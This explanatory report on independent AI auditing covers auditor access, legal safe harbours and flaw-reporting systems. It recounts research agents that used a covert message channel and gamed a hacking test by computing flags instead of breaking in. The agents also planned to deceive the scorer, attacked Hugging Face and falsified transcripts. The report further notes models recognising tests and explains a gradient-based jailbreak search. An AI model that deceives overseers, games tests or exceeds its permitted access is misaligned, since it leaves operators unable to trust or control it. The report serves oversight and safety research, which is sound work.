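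Outside investigators can easily blame the wrong actor or cause. Many of the Swarmchasers' finds are still unconfirmed, and the Pravda dispute shows how readily an auditor can move from a bad answer to a theory about who arranged it. It helps to state separately what a system did, who was running it and why it happened, and to look for a test that could disprove the explanation. GDI tried such a test by blocking 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. It did not noticeably change how many answers agreed with the false claim, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

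Outsiders could answer many of these questions if they had the developer's internal logs. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without listing its sources, so counting links would have missed some of what it had read. Outsiders also can't see how many users received a false answer or whether the developer's staff had already noticed the problem. But they can ask the developer specific questions, publish the reply or the refusal, and limit their conclusions to what the system produced.

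Publicity, money and conviction all give outside investigators reason to prefer an alarming result. Four days after its 2025 report, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI models from the kind of propaganda the report described. GDI suggests using lists of sites to exclude, which it has long compiled for advertisers, and Greene and Shapiro call for more support for tools like theirs. These interests don't make their findings wrong. NewsGuard's test with NPR produced a fairly reassuring result despite the company's interest in an alarming one.

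An auditor can reduce the temptation by registering a dated plan, with the questions, coding rules and main comparison, in a public archive before collecting any answers. The plan should also commit the auditor to publishing the result even if it is dull. For a risk score like COMPAS, it could name the standard of fairness and explain the choice. Registration suits planned audits but can't cover unplanned discoveries, such as that of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki.

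Developers should also have time to reply before publication. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a since-retired model that had never been available in ChatGPT, and Mistral pointed out that its finished product works differently from the raw model in the test. Readers need to know both things to judge the 17 per cent figure. But an auditor should set a deadline, because some developers never answer. After NewsGuard's 2024 audit, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited ten companies to respond, and none did.

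## What access do independent auditors need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the failure. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki needed only what any visitor to the site could see, but the evidence of other failures is inside the company.

### From public traces to internal systems

The table runs from what anyone can see to what only insiders normally see. Product filters are separate programs that block certain questions or answers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Reasoning records, also called chains of thought, are the text a model writes while working out what to do.

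| Access | What the investigator can do | Failures that become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Read posts, pictures, edit histories and visitor logs | Effects on other people's websites, such as the messages on DseWiki |
| Black-box access | Send prompts to the product and read the answers | Wrong, biased or harmful answers, and how often they occur |
| Access without product filters | Question the model with the filters switched off | Dangerous abilities that the filters normally hide |
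| Model weights | Examine, run and retrain the model | Suppressed abilities, rare triggers, and bias of the kind reporters found in Rotterdam's fraud model |
| Logs and reasoning records | Read what a system did and how it reasoned | Failures in training or internal use, and attempts to hide them |
| Staff and internal systems | Interview employees and see monitoring tools and decisions | Alerts that staff dismissed, and activity that nobody monitored |

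An auditor with one kind of access doesn't necessarily have the kinds above it in the table. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read the reasoning of the main model involved but could never ask it questions. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but would learn little from them about how Meta's staff tested the model.

### The case against relying on black-box access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only a system's answers can easily miss serious faults. The auditor can't test the parts of a system separately, so a good filter may hide a dangerous model. The model's explanations of its own answers are often unreliable. When the auditor finds a fault, they can learn little about its cause from the answers.

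Weights make some searches far more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding a string of 20 tokens to a prompt would make a model give instructions it should refuse. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about four million ways to change just one token in the string, and a black-box auditor has to try them one at a time. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, *g*, which shows how a small change at each position would affect the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model is closer to giving the forbidden answer. Replacing one token with another changes the loss by roughly (*e*₂ − *e*₁) · *g*, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the lists of numbers representing the old and new tokens. The auditor can therefore use one gradient calculation to rank all four million changes, and test only the most promising.

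An auditor who can retrain a model can check whether it has lost a dangerous ability or merely learned not to show it. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as well. They did not insist that auditors get their own copy of the weights, since an auditor could run the same analyses on the developer's computers.

The case for deeper access shows convincingly what auditors could do with it, but not how many more real failures they would find. No study seems to have given similar teams different levels of access to the same system and compared the results.

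A newer problem is that models can sometimes recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, warns that a deceptive model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. A model's reasoning records may show that it suspects a test, but auditors don't always get them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 behaved as it did.

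Outside testers also get little time. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

More time with finished models would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Apollo does external testing itself and would benefit from wider access, but the facts support its point here, since about 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

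### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the system is. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

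Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable systems. The leading few should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The Hugging Face attack illustrates why auditors need to look beyond the model, because it also involved an internal software store and staff who let a run continue after an alert. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

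The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a shallow test as a thorough audit. But someone would have to check that auditors award the levels honestly. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to do this, and the government to approve its standards.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the main public test of deep access so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

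On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection would favour the agents most involved in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts, all with unedited reasoning.

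The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave messages in a store of software packages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

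Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they set out to deceive it. Apparently OpenAI had never built the check they feared, and the calculated flags would have been enough to cheat. Someone who saw only the intrusion would probably have guessed that the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted an answer key. But the reasoning records pointed to a different motive, and METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

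Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but could not rule out tampering that left no trace. To check whether the transcripts were fairly complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

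#### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had asked to add. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't use the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

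OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. It stood by its findings, but an investigator that depends on companies for future access is not fully independent, even if it takes no fee.

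#### Using OpenAI's model to read the evidence

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person working full time would have needed about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using an estimated $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

The summary of *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) mentions the credits and then a warning that "that could weaken the investigation", but METR's warning was about the AI, which made mistakes that people missed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive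 when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description.

The investigators noticed no lies from their AI assistants, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. GPT-5.6 Sol was helping to investigate its own conduct, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of it. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors.

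The credits created another kind of dependence. OpenAI raised the model's rate limit tenfold and switched off filters that had blocked work on hacking. Without either change, the inquiry would have been much slower. Using a competitor's model to reread a sample of the transcripts as a check would also have required OpenAI's permission.

In October, METR used deep access to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found gaps in it, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

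### The dispute over employee-like access

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. These evaluators would be embedded, meaning they would work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made this pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

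On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research group) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the insides of models). Apollo was to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

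The four groups had less access than OpenAI's employees. Apollo's evaluators had to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with any staff it had not already approved. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

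In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI now considered the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen's wording leaves open the possibility that access would start narrow and grow later. The two sides were still negotiating.

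OpenAI's November announcement promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models", training records and flagged behaviour for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is now offering less. Access to one part of one model's training could help answer Apollo's first question but would reveal little about the other three. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

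A narrow scope isn't always a problem. METR's part of the pilot covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, but METR has only agreed to judge that run and can set its own priorities within it, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

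Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and denied being the source of a leak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to tell an auditor much.

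### Why developers limit access

Developers usually limit auditors' access to protect trade secrets. Rivals could learn from a company's training methods and use raw reasoning records to train their own models. Weights are even more sensitive, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy and whoever has it can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Each additional person with access also gives hackers another target.

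Outside testing can cause accidents. OpenAI has described third-party hacking tests, one of them at the UK AI Security Institute, in which its models reached the public internet and acted beyond the limits of the test. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which such tests often need. Someone who wants to use an unfiltered model for a crime might also pose as a researcher, so it's reasonable to check who is asking for access.

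Privacy is the best reason to withhold users' conversations, which can include medical and family matters. But an auditor may not need to read them. For example, a chatbot developer could run the auditor's code to count how often users complain of a wrong answer and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did with its welfare records.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but auditors would have the same problem with unreliable summaries that METR had, and they could not check the summaries against the originals.

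The Transluce pilot combines several of these measures. OpenAI will vet Transluce's staff, who will then work for six weeks on devices that OpenAI provides. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This reveals none of OpenAI's secrets and lets readers judge how much the auditors could see.

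Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a term that is harder to defend because such a model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo faces a similar restriction on interviews. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, don't allow OpenAI to demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

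### What the law requires, and who qualifies

The EU's clearest right to data, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, covers large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. It applies to those that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can demand non-public data from them to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't hold the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

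To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and make their results free to the public. Research organisations can include some non-profits as well as universities, so a five-person non-profit that mainly does research could qualify, though it might struggle to meet the data security requirements. A Discord group such as Swarmchasers would need to affiliate with a university or institute.

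The article has an easier route to public data, such as posts and view counts, which researchers from non-profits can use without belonging to a research organisation. Platforms do not always provide this access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

In a case like Grok's images, non-public data could include the prompts and original photographs that were missing from the outside counts. The article would not have helped with OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, because their logs belonged to an AI developer rather than a designated platform.

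The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring audits. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. They may skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they are supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning records, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

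OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but it is voluntary. Following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to test them but does not require the testers to be outsiders. The Act does let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them, including to source code.

The code sets no minimum size for an evaluator. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and good information security, and the developer chooses among those who apply. Three people carried out the Hugging Face inquiry, so a team of five could be enough. But all three came from organisations that OpenAI already knew and trusted, and the code gives an unknown group no right to be chosen.

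California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not require developers to give outside evaluators access, so a developer could comply by reporting that none were involved.

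## What legal protection and reporting channels do they need?

Most outside testing depends on an account that the developer can close at any time. An investigator may also face a lawsuit, a demand for private messages or pressure from a government. These risks come from different sources, so a promise that removes one may not remove the others.

### Terms of service and account bans

Developers' terms of service usually forbid users from seeking harmful answers or getting around safeguards, but an auditor has to do both to test whether the safeguards work. For example, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). A private researcher could lose an account for using the same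 prompts.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that, unlike much of the web, AI systems require an account, which the company can restrict. A banned researcher may therefore have no way to study the product.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the suspensions were justified. The exception is the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

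Longpre and colleagues also accuse Midjourney of changing its terms to deter such research, but in the clause they quote, the company threatens users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and does not mention research.

Fear of a ban may do more damage than actual bans. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests or shared findings only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, because nobody can suspend a researcher who runs a downloaded copy. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who went ahead with safety research. They exclude anyone who gave up beforehand, so they can't show how much research the terms prevent.

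### Computer and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Violators can face criminal charges and civil lawsuits. Researchers worry that breaking a chatbot's terms of service could make their access unauthorised.

The Supreme Court reduced this risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are allowed to use part of a system don't break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But it left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits.

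In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy covers work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot's wrong answers about an election may not count as one. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

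The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and submitted ChatGPT answers that reproduced its articles. In 2024, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products to get those answers. OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case, not suing a researcher, but its argument shows that a developer can describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A chatbot's filters might count as such a measure. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one already covers security research. In 2023, a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

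The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The refusal doesn't make the research illegal, but it suggests that researchers need protection from account bans and restrictive contracts more than they need another copyright exemption.

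### X's lawsuit and OpenAI's subpoenas

The Center for Countering Digital Hate fought a lawsuit from X before it estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. X sued in July 2023, after the Center published research on hate speech on the platform. X accused the Center of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and of using another organisation's login to reach data at a monitoring company, and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising.

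In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, partly under a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the research was false. Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The non-profit kept working, but even a defendant who wins at the first stage has to pay lawyers and spend months on the case.

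A group can also be drawn into somebody else's lawsuit. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it. The blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, called the subpoenas "corporate bullying with a legal veneer", but the post is a polemic and gives no evidence of OpenAI's motives. Kwon's explanation is more persuasive for Encode than for the Midas Project, which had not joined the case. Whatever the motive, employees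 who know that a watchdog may have to hand over its messages have good reason not to write to it.

### The American visa bans

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions the five disliked. Two of them, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, run organisations that have since published audits of AI systems. The others were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the two heads of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

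Ahmed, who is British, was already living in Washington as a permanent resident. He sued, and within two days a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

Both organisations kept working after the bans. Ahmed's organisation published its count of Grok's images a month later, and Melford's tested whether chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. Such bans might deter a smaller group, particularly if its staff need to meet American funders or testify before Congress.

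### What did OpenAI's lawyers do?

Some of the most serious allegations in the German wiki case concern OpenAI's investigation. Four people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. A spokesperson responded that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

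Willison called this denial "quite narrow". OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of one incident, but the sources had described resistance to a wider inquiry, so both statements could be literally true.

Nolan went further in Fortune, writing that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet about the wiki. She attributed this to the Reuters story, but in the text published on 4 September, Reuters reported only that officials kept the incident secret. According to Nolan, OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

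Willison also doubted that there had been a cover-up, because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But the messages had been public for about three months before the researchers recognised them, so someone at OpenAI might well have expected them to stay unnoticed. The explanation could also be less sinister, since company lawyers often worry that a written investigation will become evidence in a lawsuit and may resist a wider one for that reason.

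Internal documents could settle the matter, but independent investigators cannot subpoena them as a state attorney general can. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

### Can employees give outsiders evidence?

The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the end of September. OpenAI accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some of it with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers deny mishandling information. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, but it isn't known whether any of it related to the agents' misbehaviour.

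Congressman Casar said OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

American whistleblower law might not have helped them anyway. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who wrote on X that California generally protects employees who report to the government, the police or someone inside their company, but generally not those who go to a private group or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

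His view has some merit, since an employee who gives secrets to an outside group may harm users as well as the company. But the protected routes don't always work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had warned top executives months before the agents' attacks. An employee in that position can still go to a regulator. If the regulator does nothing, the employee could lose their job for giving the evidence to an independent investigator.

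### A safe harbour in two halves

Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow published rules. The developer would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

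A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts closed by mistake. It would also run a research access programme with independent, timely review, and could not refuse a project because the results might hurt the company. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours to cover lawsuits and suspensions.

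In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules and would not disrupt services or violate anyone's privacy. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete every copy.

The duty to delete conflicts with OHCHR's advice to preserve evidence, which could be a problem for journalists. A researcher who deletes leaked conversations may later be unable to prove the leak occurred. A safe harbour could allow an independent body to hold the evidence, or the researcher could keep a hash of the conversations and ask a court to compare it with the developer's copy.

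Neither half of the safe harbour protects against criminal charges, which only a government can rule out. This matters most for sexual images of children, because possessing them can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them. A developer also can't authorise access to another company's website. The volunteers who followed OpenAI's agents from one site to another would have needed the site owners' permission to go beyond the public pages.

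#### Which developers have adopted one?

In 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would allow outside testing. They have followed through unevenly, according to a Stanford assessment quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' policies in early 2024 and found that none comprehensively protected outside research, as summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

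After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbour beyond security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It remained unclear exactly which activities these terms covered; a journalist's work might not count as academic, for example. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and both reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. That greatly weakens the protection, because a company embarrassed by a finding would be judging the person who found it.

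In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a standard text for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if third parties sue over authorised work. These promises apply only to systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits when more companies invite testers, but researchers would still gain from having one set of rules to read.

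HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that has adopted the new text. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check for it before they start. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing at the time. OpenAI chose the members of its network of testers, some of whom might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

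### Would bad actors shelter behind such promises?

Developers have good reason to worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour protects people based on how they act, whatever they call themselves. Anyone claiming its protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and using a model to commit a crime would remain illegal.

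This answer is convincing for the legal half, because a promise not to sue people who promptly report the flaws they find is unlikely to encourage somebody planning a fraud. It is less convincing for the technical half, because developers suspend accounts to stop harm before it happens. By the time a review exposes someone posing as a researcher, that person may already have the instructions they wanted.

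Appeals are also hard to judge, because genuine researchers are rare. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts for seeking dangerous information, and all the owners appeal. Only 50 are researchers. If reviewers recognise every researcher but wrongly believe 1 per cent of the other 9,950 owners, about 100 of the roughly 150 accounts they restore will belong to impostors.

Approving researchers in advance would reduce this problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vet researchers and give them traceable access keys, so that the institution is responsible for misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But developers might choose only friendly institutions, and unaffiliated volunteers would again have nowhere to apply.

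A sensible compromise would be to require advance approval for tests that could produce material such as weapon instructions, and to rely on appeals for most others. Asking a chatbot about elections in Hesse, for example, poses little danger.

### Laws against abusive lawsuits

Developers choose whether to offer a safe harbour, so investigators also need legal protection from those that don't. The EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits in April 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element against people who speak on matters of public interest. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early. The court can also make the claimant provide security for costs, and can order a claimant who has abused the process to pay the defendant's costs and a penalty.

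The directive also helps Europeans when a company from outside the EU sues them abroad. Their home courts can refuse to enforce an abusive foreign judgment, and defendants can seek compensation there. This would help a group such as AlgorithmWatch in Berlin if an American company sued it in Texas.

However, "manifestly unfounded" is a demanding standard. An investigator who broke a website's terms may not meet that standard, even if the company sued only because it disliked the findings.

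| Risk | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour | Law against abusive lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No | Yes | No |
| Lawsuit by the developer | Yes, if the researcher followed the rules | No | If the claim is baseless or abusive |
| Lawsuit by someone else | At most, support from the developer | No | If the claim is baseless or abusive |
| Criminal charge | No | No | No |
| Subpoena in another case | No | No | Rarely |
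| Visa ban | No | No | No |

Investigators facing subpoenas or visa bans mostly have to rely on ordinary courts, as Ahmed did. They can also limit what a subpoena could expose by keeping only the records they need about their sources, as long as they don't destroy anything once a legal demand is likely.

### How should a researcher report a flaw?

A researcher who has permission to test a system may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know that the developers' channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form used by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53.

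*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes a three-part remedy, which Longpre and Appel summarise. The first part is a standard flaw report, which lists the system, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it and the policy it violates. It also includes tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first.

The second is a flaw bounty, a payment for each valid report. Many developers already pay for reports of security flaws. Longpre and Appel want them to include failures of safety and trustworthiness, such as bad mental health advice. Bounties could encourage more people to look for flaws, but a developer could also buy silence by paying only those who keep a flaw secret. The developer should therefore state in its published rules when a researcher may go public.

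The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who needs them. A flaw can affect several developers' models and the many products built on them, and the researcher now has to find and notify each company. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a centre could distribute reports through subscriptions. Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to everything tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The researcher would file one report, and the tags would determine who received it.

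Longpre and colleagues have built part of such a system. Their form has only six required fields, though a researcher can fill in up to 30. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities instead of accepting the evidence. Otherwise, the researcher can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

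The form does not store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms. But there is no evidence yet that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also can't make a developer act on a report. According to a summary of a Straits Times article, outside researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI that were initially dismissed. OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported issues.

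The agents on the German wiki would have been awkward to report with any of these forms, because the researchers had no model version or prompt to report and the people affected were website owners. Volunteers could not tell whose agents had left similar messages elsewhere. A coordination centre could have asked several developers, and warned site owners while it waited for answers.

### Advance notice or prompt publication?

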